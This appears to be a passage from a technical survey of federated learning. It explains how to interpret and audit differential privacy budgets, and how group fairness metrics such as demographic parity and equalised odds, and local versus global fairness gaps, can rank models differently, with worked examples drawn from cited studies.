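At epsilon 8, e^epsilon is nearly 3,000, so the first limit exceeds 100% and the second still allows an almost perfect attack. Epsilon 1 looks strict in the middle column and lenient in the last, because an attack can gain its advantage at a false positive rate too high to identify anyone with confidence.

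*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, reports a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation. The final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) includes changes that NIST says make the language more precise.

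Delta must be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of records. Near and Darais point out that a system could pick one of n people at random, publish that person's data, and still satisfy the definition with a delta just above 1/n. Even with a smaller delta, the risk adds up across records. A system that published each of 10,000 patients' records with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with epsilon 0 and delta 0.00001, but would have about a 10% chance of exposing someone. Gaussian noise, the usual kind in federated learning, does not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

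### What a large epsilon proves

An epsilon of 8 or 200 does not show that a system leaks. In Aerni and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD with an epsilon in the thousands or higher resisted attacks on canaries better than five other defences. The limit epsilon sets assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data, every detail of the algorithm except the noise, and every intermediate version of the model. Real attackers usually know less. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) estimated a far lower epsilon for an attacker who sees only the final model than for one who sees every update to it.

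Resistance to attacks is weaker evidence of privacy than a small epsilon, because it covers only the attacks that someone has tried. In the NIST soybean exercise, an epsilon of 200 looked safe against one attack, but another attack revealed leakage. An epsilon of 1 would have limited both attacks, and any later one, without anyone having to run them.

### Records, patients and clients

The definition of neighbouring datasets determines the *privacy unit*. Neighbouring datasets differ by one record under record-level differential privacy, and by all of one client's data under client-level differential privacy.

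Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than epsilon in many ways. In their example, one customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes sold in October. Protecting single purchases hides whether the customer bought 610 or 611, but an attacker might still learn that they bought more than 200 rather than fewer than 30. Protecting single smart meter readings also does not hide a household's habits.

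Suppose each phone holds 50 messages and a system has a record-level epsilon of 1. Removing one message changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, so removing all 50 can change it by a factor of up to e^50. The phone's owner therefore has a client-level guarantee of only epsilon 50. A second system with a client-level epsilon of 8 gives the owner a stronger guarantee, even though its reported epsilon is higher. The first system still gives a stronger guarantee for any single message.

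Delta grows too. If it starts at 0.00001, the same calculation puts it above 1 for 13 or more messages, and a guarantee with a delta of 1 or more places no limit on what can leak.

In a federation of hospitals, the natural unit to protect is all of one patient's records across the hospitals. Record-level protection is too weak for a patient with twelve scans, and client-level protection has to hide whether an entire hospital took part, which requires a lot of noise if there are only five. Engineers can protect the whole patient by using at most k records per patient and multiplying the noise by k. If the cap applies separately at each hospital, however, a patient who has visited three of them gets less protection than the budget suggests.

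### Who adds the noise

In the standard method for client-level protection, as Andrew and colleagues describe it, the server shrinks any update above a fixed size, averages the updates and adds Gaussian noise. The budget then limits what people can learn from the released models, but not what the server can learn from the updates it receives. A federation could truthfully advertise a small epsilon while its server could still try reconstruction attacks on every client.

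| Who adds the noise | Whom the client has to trust |
|---|---|
| The server, after receiving the updates | The server |
| Each client adds a small share, and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy sum | The protocol, and enough other clients to add their shares |
| Each client adds enough to protect its own update | Nobody else |

The last arrangement reduces accuracy the most. If each of 6,500 phones adds as much noise as the server would add to the whole sum, the sum contains about 80 (√6,500) times as much noise. Hospitals have another option because each holds many patients' records. A hospital can add record-level noise while it trains on those records. This protects its patients from the server, but they still have to trust the hospital.

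### Equal budgets with different protection

Most training procedures satisfy many pairs of epsilon and delta. The *privacy profile* gives the smallest delta for each epsilon, and contains the same information as the trade-off function, which gives the best attack's error rates. A published budget is usually just one point on the profile. Engineers can reach that point with different combinations of noise, number of training steps and share of records used in each step. The resulting profiles differ elsewhere and often cross, in which case the Blackwell theorem does not rank them.

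Kaissis and colleagues compare such systems by the attacker's lowest possible chance of error, R(π), when the attacker believes beforehand that the record is in the data with probability π. Their Delta-divergence from system M to system N is

Δ(M‖N) = the largest value of R_M(π) − R_N(π) over all π

This is the worst-case regret of choosing N instead of M. For systems A and B from the earlier example of crossing curves, the regret is 8.7 percentage points of attacker error for choosing B and 2 points for choosing A. Someone who wants to minimise worst-case regret would therefore choose A, although A reveals one member in twenty with certainty. The Delta-divergence compares overall chances of error and gives no special weight to identifications that are certain.

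Kaissis and colleagues compared a DP-SGD system that used 1% of the records in each of 500 steps with systems that used 4% to 90% of the records in each of 534 to 1,500 steps and added more noise to compensate. All had epsilon 8 and delta 0.00001. The regret of switching from the first system reached about 12 percentage points. It was highest for large samples and many steps, the settings that current practice favours for accuracy. In a related comparison at epsilon 4, a regret of this size corresponded to a 15% increase in vulnerability to reconstruction attacks.

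The ranking can also depend on the attacker's prior belief. For another pair of DP-SGD systems, the worst-case regret was 0.02 for choosing the first and 0.01 for choosing the second. Giving more weight to attackers who were already fairly sure either way reduced the regret of choosing the first to zero and reversed the order.

Measured leakage also varies at a fixed budget. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, models with the same epsilon and delta can leak significantly different amounts if their batch size, learning rate or number of steps differs. The privacy profile cannot explain all of this variation, since the standard calculation for DP-SGD does not use the learning rate.

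### Reporting one Gaussian parameter

Publishing the whole profile would avoid the problem, but a curve is harder to report and compare than a number. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, propose a single number, mu. A system with a given mu is at least as hard to attack as the following guessing game. The attacker sees one number and has to tell whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on mu, both with standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, the limit on the attack is

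true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + mu)

One image network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of epsilon 8 and delta 0.00001. These two numbers alone do not rule out an attack with a true positive rate above 99.9% at a 10% false positive rate. The network's actual trade-off function allows at most 61% at that false positive rate. The Gaussian differential privacy parameter mu, which is 1.57 for this network, describes the whole function almost exactly. With this mu, the limit on the true positive rate is about 6% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

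The next table shows how much this extra information matters. Its epsilons come from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026), and its last two columns give the highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Mu | Epsilon at delta 0.00001 | Limit from epsilon and delta alone | Limit from mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
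| 1 | 4.4 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 10 | over 99.9% | 13.8% |

A single parameter, mu, also makes systems comparable when they report different deltas. Gaussian noise with epsilon 8 at a delta of one in a billion gives a mu of 1.26, which is slightly safer than epsilon 6 at a delta of 0.00001, where mu is 1.31. Mu also makes it easier to convert a record-level guarantee to a client-level one. A record-level epsilon of 1 at delta 0.00001 corresponds to a mu of 0.27, and for a client with 50 records mu is at most 50 times as large, or 13.5. The client-level epsilon of 8 corresponds to a mu of 1.67, so it still gives that client a far stronger guarantee.

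Existing advice about safe budgets uses epsilon. To convert it to mu, Kulynych and Honkela recommend dividing epsilon by 5, so an epsilon of 1 becomes a mu of 0.2. They matched the two by how well the strongest membership-inference attack succeeds under each. Different measures of success gave somewhat different values of mu, and dividing by 5 is a fairly cautious choice.

Mu does not suit every system. System A has no finite mu because it can let an attacker identify someone with certainty, which no finite shift between two bell curves allows. A system with only a single proven (epsilon, delta) guarantee has no finite mu either. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest using the Delta-divergence to check how closely mu fits the trade-off function. A result below 0.01 means that mu overstates the highest possible advantage by at most 2 percentage points. DP-SGD usually meets this threshold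 when it runs for at least 400 steps with noise at least twice the cap on each record's influence. If the fit is poor, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the trade-off function itself or another tight guarantee.

Engineers can also set the noise level directly from a limit on attack success, without choosing an epsilon. Kulynych and colleagues found that this could halve the noise needed for the same attack risk, and it raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points in a text sentiment classification test. But they warn against using advantage as the limit, because this can make attacks stronger at low false positive rates.

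### Budgets set person by person

Some methods let people choose their own epsilon, and some of these enforce the choices by using cautious people's records less often. Training needs batches of a certain average size, so it has to use other people's records more often. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that each person's chosen budget still holds, but the rest of their privacy profile changes as a result.

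For a person with epsilon 8, the highest possible attack advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, and it was higher when many others chose stricter budgets. To test this in practice, the researchers ran the LiRA attack, usually with 512 shadow models. Vulnerability rose significantly with the share of people on the stricter budget in nine of ten set-ups, all except the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The researchers had chosen a very small delta, a trillionth, to make the effect easier to detect, and they expect it to be weaker in more usual settings.

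Whoever assigns the budgets can also exploit the effect, as can a group of participants who choose strict budgets to expose someone else. Such attacks succeeded against 62% of the people targeted. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to each person's guarantee, a cap on the Delta-divergence. Another solution, which leaves everyone else's privacy profile unchanged, is to limit the influence of cautious people's records instead of using them less often.

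### Auditing a privacy budget

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, but the software may contain mistakes. An *audit* attacks the system and calculates the smallest epsilon that could explain the attack's success, which gives a lower limit. Rearranging the two limits on membership inference gives an estimate equal to the larger of

log[(true positive rate − delta) / false positive rate]

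and

log[(1 − false positive rate − delta) / (1 − true positive rate)]

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies the canary as a training member for 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. The estimate of epsilon is log(0.30/0.01), or 3.4. Allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that epsilon is at least about 2.7. If the developers claimed an epsilon of 1, their proof or their code must be wrong. If they claimed 8, the audit is consistent with any true value from 2.7 to 8.

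An audit's result depends partly on the number of runs. Even if the attack made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, the auditor could establish only that epsilon was at least about 5.6. A ranking of systems by audited epsilon can therefore reflect differences between the audits rather than differences in privacy.

Training thousands of models is impractical for most developers. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses a method that needs only one training run. The auditor adds a random half of a set of canaries to the training data, then guesses from the final model which ones were included. The auditor reports the largest epsilon that the number of correct guesses can rule out. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves on yes-or-no guesses by fitting a bell curve to the canaries' scores over the whole training run.

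Results from different auditing tools may not mean the same thing. One method in the toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) calculates a confidence interval at each threshold and reports the highest upper limit. This is a cautious estimate of leakage, but it does not show that epsilon is at least that large.

Federated training makes audits harder because a run can take weeks and the auditor may not have data similar to the clients'. Andrew and colleagues therefore add canary clients that send random updates during the normal training run. In a model with many weights, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to 0. For a canary that did not take part, the cosine between its update and the model's overall change has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of weights, or 0.001 for a model with a million weights. If the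 canaries that took part have noticeably higher cosines, the model has retained a trace of their updates, and the auditor can calculate epsilon from the difference between the two distributions.

Andrew and colleagues prove that this gives the correct epsilon when the server adds Gaussian noise once and the model has very many weights. For a full training run, it gives an estimate. CANIFE, an earlier federated method, uses specially designed canary records to measure leakage in each round, then extrapolates to the whole run. It assumes that each client is selected independently in each round, which real systems cannot arrange.

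A client may be eligible for training but never selected. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating synthetic data, allows for this by giving each canary user a certain chance of taking part. Suppose an attack always detects participation and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The estimated epsilon is about 6.9 if every canary takes part, but falls to 4.6 if each has a 10% chance, because the attack then detects only about 10% of them. In the Gboard run described earlier, fewer than a quarter of the available phones contributed. An audit that made every canary phone take part would therefore have overstated the risk to the owner of a typical available phone.

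## Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds

Privacy metrics measure what others can learn about the people whose records trained a model, while group fairness metrics compare how the finished model treats different groups, such as women and men. The common group fairness metrics all use the numbers of qualified and unqualified people in each group, and how many of each the model selects. "Qualified" may mean, for example, able to repay a loan or in need of treatment.

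For two groups, A and B, the most widely used metrics are these:

demographic parity gap = |selection rate in A − selection rate in B|

equal opportunity gap = |true positive rate in A − true positive rate in B|

equalised odds gap = the larger of the equal opportunity gap and |false positive rate in A − false positive rate in B|

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds.

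*Predictive parity* requires the same precision in each group, so that selected people are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group. *Calibration* applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, and requires that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that probability, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are qualified.

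Each criterion answers a different complaint.

| Criterion | What someone could complain of if it fails |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | "My group gets fewer places." |
| Equal opportunity | "I was qualified, but I had a lower chance than qualified people in the other group." |
| Equalised odds | The same, or "Unqualified people in the other group get through more often than those in mine." |
| Predictive parity | "Selected people from my group are more often qualified, so we probably face a higher bar." |
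| Calibration | "People in my group with my score repay more often than others with that score, but the bank treats us alike." |

### Two models in opposite order

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, with 50 qualified in A and 30 in B. Model 1 selects exactly the qualified people. Model 2 selects 40 people from each group.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
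|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 50 of 50 | 30 of 30 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 30 |
| Unqualified people selected | 0 of 50 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Model 1 has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and an equalised odds gap of 0, while Model 2 has a demographic parity gap of 0 and an equalised odds gap of 0.20. The two metrics therefore rank the models in opposite order, even without sampling noise or calculation errors.

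The cause is the difference in *base rates*, the share of each group that is qualified. If a group has base rate p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, its selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f, or f + p(t − f). If both groups have the same t and f, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

demographic parity gap = (t − f) × difference in base rates

For Model 1, the gap is 1 × 0.20 = 0.20. A less accurate model with a true positive rate (t) of 80% and a false positive rate (f) of 10% in both groups would have a gap of 0.14. The gap is zero only when t equals f, that is, when the model selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones. Among models with equalised odds, ranking by demographic parity therefore favours those that are worse at distinguishing qualified people from unqualified ones.

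Base rates can differ greatly within a federation. With the pneumonia rates from the chest X-ray study, a model with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 5% at both hospitals would flag 29% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai and 6% at the NIH.

*LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal between two methods for making federated models fairer, FairFed and FCFL. The researchers divided face photographs among five simulated clients, trained models to recognise smiles, and compared racial groups across all the clients' data. When the clients' data differed most, FairFed had the smaller demographic parity gap (0.098 against 0.137), but FCFL had the smaller equalised odds gap (0.052 against 0.059). The two metrics also ranked the methods differently when the clients' data differed moderately, but FCFL did better on both when the data was most alike. Each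 method's accuracy differs between the two comparisons, so the researchers probably trained separate models for each criterion, in which case the reversal is between methods rather than between two particular models.

### The impossibility theorems

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because the quantities they cited are linked by an equation:

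false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and the same true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. More generally, if base rates differ and precision is equal, the two groups cannot also have equal true and false positive rates. Chouldechova calculates that to equalise the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

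Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, give equal base rates and perfect prediction as the two exceptions to the theorem. The equation allows a slightly wider exception than perfect prediction, because a model with no false positives has a precision of 100% in both groups even if it misses many qualified people. In the example above, a model that selected 25 of the 50 qualified people in A, 15 of the 30 in B and nobody else would satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds.

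*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for scores. It concerns three conditions: the stricter version of calibration, equal average scores for qualified people in both groups, and equal average scores for unqualified people in both groups. Scores can meet all three only if they predict perfectly or the base rates are equal.

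The proof is short. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. For groups of 100 with 50 and 30 qualified people,

50y + 50x = 50

30y + 70x = 30

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The argument does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies equally to federated models, other models and human judges.

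### How close is close enough

Both theorems concern exact equality, which few evaluators demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The larger the differences an evaluator accepts, the further prediction can be from perfect, or base rates from equal.

Bell and colleagues allowed the groups' true positive rates, false positive rates and precision to differ by up to 5 percentage points each. They found many combinations that met these limits when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. Chouldechova had also noted that allowing a small difference in precision makes many more error rates possible.

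To extend the earlier example, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 500 qualified in A and 300 in B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | 5 points |
| Unqualified people selected | 50 of 500 (10%) | 35 of 700 (5%) | 5 points |
| Precision | 89% | 88% | 1 point |

The model is within the limits on all three measures, but unqualified people in A are twice as likely to be selected as those in B. If selection meant a high-risk rating, this would be roughly the disparity ProPublica objected to. The demographic parity gap is also 16 points.

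Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met their fairness limits at a given precision. When predicting employment in US census data, they found such selections at every size they tried, whether they compared groups by race or by sex. For one outcome on a Ukrainian language exam, with base rates of 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, they found none. For diabetes, with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, they found them only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients.

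Their search used the true outcomes, so it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it without knowing who is qualified. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, take a more practical approach. They adjust a trained model's predictions to keep violations of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity small together, and report little loss of performance.

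*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from experiments of this kind that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. This conclusion is reasonable where base rates are similar and a gap of a few points does little harm, but it is less convincing for rare outcomes, where a gap of 5 points can mean that one group experiences several times as many errors.

### Labels, benefits and burdens

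The choice between demographic parity and the criteria based on error rates depends partly on whether the labels are correct. Suppose the label "qualified" in the two-model example comes from past hiring decisions, and managers wrongly turned down 20 qualified people in group B. Both groups then have 50 qualified people. Model 1 selects all 50 in A but only 30 in B, so its true equal opportunity gap is 0.40, not the 0 calculated from the labels. If the ten people labelled unqualified whom Model 2 selects in B are among those 20, Model 2 selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in each group and has an equalised odds gap of 0. Correcting the labels therefore reverses the two models' ranking on both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

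Predictive parity and calibration also depend on the labels. Chouldechova notes that data on reoffending omit reoffenders whom the police never catch. The police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national statistics she cites. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, every metric that uses these data may be misleading.

Demographic parity needs no labels, which is its main advantage when past decisions were discriminatory. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out perfect predictions when base rates differ. It also allows an employer to choose carefully from group A and at random from group B. In the two-model example, choosing 40 people at random from B would select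 about 12 who are qualified, and the demographic parity gap would still be 0.

A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues add that the criterion gives developers a reason to collect better data about every group, because it limits a model's performance on all groups to what the model can achieve on the group it predicts worst. Critics of levelling down could object to this limit, since the easiest way to comply may be to make worse decisions about the groups the model predicts better.

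Calibration has long been an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. But calibration alone permits very crude scores. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, although it would judge people only by their group.

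It also matters whether a positive decision helps or harms the person. For a loan or a place in a tutoring programme, the person wronged is usually a qualified applicant who is turned down, and the equal opportunity gap measures this. For a high-risk rating that leads to a longer sentence, it is someone who would not have reoffended, and that harm appears in the gap between false positive rates. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum, then among people who do not reoffend

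difference in average penalty = (maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

With penalties of 2 or 12 months and a 20-percentage-point difference in false positive rates, one group would serve two months longer on average. If the same rating instead gave people access to support, the people it missed would be the ones with a complaint.

The choice of metric also depends on which error does more harm, and to whom. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity where false negatives are the greater concern, as they usually are in cancer screening. For reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. But a false positive harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, and who has little reason to accept that weighting.

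None of these criteria can show why a model treats groups differently. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics for outcomes, groups and scores. In one, the best score uses group membership directly. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays a loan. Every gap calculated from those statistics is the same in both cases, although many people would consider only the first discriminatory.

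### Ratios, averages, categories and thresholds

Evaluators who use the same criterion can still rank systems differently if some compare groups by the difference between their rates and others by the ratio. If one bank approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and another approves 10% and 5%, the second has the smaller difference but the first has the more equal ratio, 0.80 against 0.50. The "80% rule" in American discrimination law uses the ratio. However, the ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts approvals or rejections. The first bank rejects 50% of group A and 60% of group B, and the second rejects 90% and 95%, so the second has the more equal ratio of rejection rates.

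With more than two groups, evaluators also have to choose between the largest gap and an average. Suppose one model selects 50%, 50%, 50% and 20% of four groups, and another selects 50%, 50%, 25% and 25%. The first has the larger maximum gap (30 points against 25), but the second has the larger average gap over all pairs (16.7 points against 15). *LoGoFair* uses the largest gap between two groups, while *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with the whole population. For two groups of equal size, *FedFACT*'s method halves the demographic parity gap, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

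Broad categories can hide differences between the groups within them. If a model selects 20% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of white women and 20% of white men, and the four groups are equally large, it selects 40% of each sex and 40% of each race, despite the 40-point gap between the four groups. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing people by both race and sex never reduces the largest difference in base rates. It usually increases that difference, which leaves fewer models that can satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Smaller groups also give noisier rates, so the largest measured gap tends to grow with the number of groups even when the model treats them all equally.

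The decision threshold matters as well. COMPAS satisfies predictive parity only if the threshold for "high risk" is a score of 4 or higher, although its error rates differ between the groups at every threshold Chouldechova considers. Two models can also change places:

| True positive rates in groups A and B | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% and 50% | 92% and 90% |
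| Model Y | 58% and 55% | 90% and 80% |

Model Y has a smaller equal opportunity gap than Model X at the strict threshold, but a larger one at the loose threshold. If the threshold is so loose that a model approves everyone, its demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps are all zero. Hardt and colleagues show that separate thresholds for each group can equalise true positive rates, but equalising false positive rates as well may require deciding some cases at random.

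### Five online classrooms

*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Link Predictions Among Peers in Online Classrooms Using Federated Learning* (Hridi, Hoq and colleagues, 2025) tests models that predict which pairs of students will interact in a course's online forum. Each of the five courses is a client. The data contains no demographic information, so the paper applies the fairness criteria to classrooms instead of groups of people. It compares training on pooled data with federated averaging and FedALA, which lets each client combine the shared model with its own. The table gives true positive rates, then false positive rates.

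| Course | Pooled data | Federated averaging | FedALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 83%, 3% | 81%, 5% | 84%, 3% |
| English composition | 72%, 4% | 76%, 5% | 74%, 4% |
| Shakespeare | 72%, 5% | 77%, 7% | 68%, 4% |
| Machine learning | 81%, 10% | 71%, 8% | 85%, 11% |
| Software development | 28%, 2% | 37%, 3% | 68%, 5% |
| Largest gap, in points | 55, 8 | 44, 5 | 17, 8 |

FedALA clearly has the smallest equal opportunity gap, but federated averaging has the smallest gap in false positive rates, so Hridi and colleagues drew no conclusion about equalised odds. The usual definition of equalised odds takes the larger of the two gaps, which would have ranked FedALA first at 17 points, followed by federated averaging at 44 and pooled data at 55.

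Federated averaging does best when the rates are compared as ratios instead of differences. The measure divides the lowest rate by the highest, for true positives and false positives separately, and takes the lower of the two ratios. Federated averaging scores 0.38, FedALA 0.27 and pooled data 0.20. FedALA does worse on this measure because its false positive rates range from 3% to 11%, a gap of only 8 percentage points but a nearly fourfold ratio.

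FedALA's lead also depends entirely on the software course, the smallest, with about 380 student pairs in its test set. Without that course, the largest gap in true positive rates would be 17 points for FedALA, 11 for pooled data and 10 for federated averaging, and FedALA would also have the largest gap in false positive rates. But there is no good reason to exclude the course on which the other two methods did worst. Compared with federated averaging, FedALA raised the software course's true positive rate from 37% to 68%, while the Shakespeare course's rate fell from 77% to 68%.

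## Fairness inside clients, between clients and over the whole population

Group fairness metrics compare groups of people, but in a federation those people belong to different clients. An evaluator can calculate the gap between groups within one client's data (the *local gap*) or across all clients' pooled data (the *global gap*). The evaluator can also ignore groups and compare how well the model works for each client, as in the online classrooms. A system that does well in one of these comparisons may do badly in another.

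### Local and global gaps

Suppose two banks use the same model to approve loans, and most applicants from group A go to bank 1 while most from group B go to bank 2.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 |
| Bank 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 |
| Both banks | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.24 |

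Both local gaps are 0, but the global gap is 0.24, because most of group A applies where the model approves more people.

Gaps inside clients can also cancel out over the whole population. Suppose each of two banks has 50 applicants from each group. The model approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B at bank 1, and 30% of A and 70% of B at bank 2. Each local gap is 0.40, but over both banks the model approves 50 of 100 people in each group, so the global gap is 0.

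A short formula covers both cases. For each client, let a be its share of all the people in group A and b its share of all those in group B, and let p and q be the selection rates of A and B there. Then

selection rate of A − selection rate of B = sum of b × (p − q) + sum of (a − b) × p

where both sums run over the clients. The first sum is an average of the local differences, in which differences in opposite directions cancel out. The second comes from the uneven distribution of the groups across clients. In the first example it is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is the whole gap.

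The two sums can have opposite signs. If each bank in the first pair approved 5 percentage points more of group B, each would slightly favour B, but the model would still approve 52% of A and 33% of B across the two banks combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, prove that neither local nor global fairness implies the other. They measure unfairness by *mutual information*, which is how much a decision reveals about the person's group, in bits. Global disparity is the mutual information between decision and group over the whole population. Local disparity is the same quantity when the person's client is known. Both are zero exactly when the corresponding demographic parity gaps are zero. The proof splits the two disparities into three components, which the paper illustrates with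 two banks.

| Component | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Unique disparity | Both banks approve all men and no women | Local and global |
| Redundant disparity | The bank with 90% men approves everyone, and the bank with 90% women approves nobody | Global only |
| Masked disparity | One bank approves only men, and the other only women | Local only |

In the second row, the local disparity is 0 and the global disparity is 0.53 bits. If the banks are the same size, the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women. Making every bank fair internally would not change this gap.

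If every client has the same mix of groups, a equals b everywhere and the second sum in the formula is zero. The global gap then cannot exceed the largest local gap, so local fairness guarantees global fairness. The converse does not hold, as the example with opposite preferences shows. The same formula applies to equal opportunity, with a and b as shares of the qualified people in each group.

When groups are unevenly spread across clients, closing both the local and global gaps can lower accuracy. In the first example, removing the global gap while keeping both local gaps at 0 requires both banks to approve the same share of applicants, even if bank 2's applicants are less able to repay. Duan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using skin images from five simulated clients. They limited the local gaps to 0.05 and then tightened the limit on the global gap from 0.3 to 0.05. Accuracy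 stayed at 73.6% when women made up 40% of every client's patients, but fell from 71.9% to 70.1% when their share ranged from 10% to 90% across clients.

The gap inside a client matters to a woman who applies to bank 2, because she can compare her treatment with that of the men who apply there, and the bank can be held responsible for its own decisions. A regulator or a hospital network that serves a whole city also needs to know the gap over the whole population, to see whether one group gets fewer loans or worse diagnoses overall.

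### When the best method depends on the level

Some training methods are designed to reduce local gaps and others to reduce the global gap. Duan and colleagues compared several of them on ACSPublicCoverage, a set of US census records, with each of the 50 states as a client. The models predicted whether a person had public health insurance, and the metric was the equal opportunity gap between white and non-white people. The local figure is the average of the states' gaps.

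| Method | Average local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| FCFL | 0.051 | 0.032 | 76.5% |
| FairFed | 0.091 | 0.003 | 76.4% |
| New method, local limit only | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| New method, global limit only | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| New method, both limits | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |

FCFL has the smaller local gap and FairFed the smaller global gap, which in each case is the kind of gap the method targets. The local comparison is less certain, because over five runs the local gap varied by about 0.02 for FCFL and 0.03 for FairFed, and the difference between the two methods is only 0.04.

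The last three rows show the researchers' own method, which trains a model by federated averaging and then adjusts its decisions separately for each group at each client. With a limit on the global gap alone, the method almost eliminated that gap but raised the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163, well beyond the variation between runs. The method optimises accuracy within its limits, so the adjusted decisions probably favoured white people in some states and non-white people in others, and the differences cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the global gap would have ranked this version among the fairest, although within states it was on average less fair than a model with no fairness correction.

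However, a limit on global gaps cut the average local gap by more than 40% on the skin images and on Adult, an older set of census records. A limit on local gaps alone reduced the global gap on all three datasets, by 19% to 90%.

How FCFL and FairFed rank also depends on how the data is divided. When Duan and colleagues split the Adult dataset into people with and without a doctorate, FairFed had the smaller gap at both levels. In *LoGoFair*, Zhang and colleagues divided the same dataset among five simulated clients and varied how unevenly the groups were spread. The table gives demographic parity gaps.

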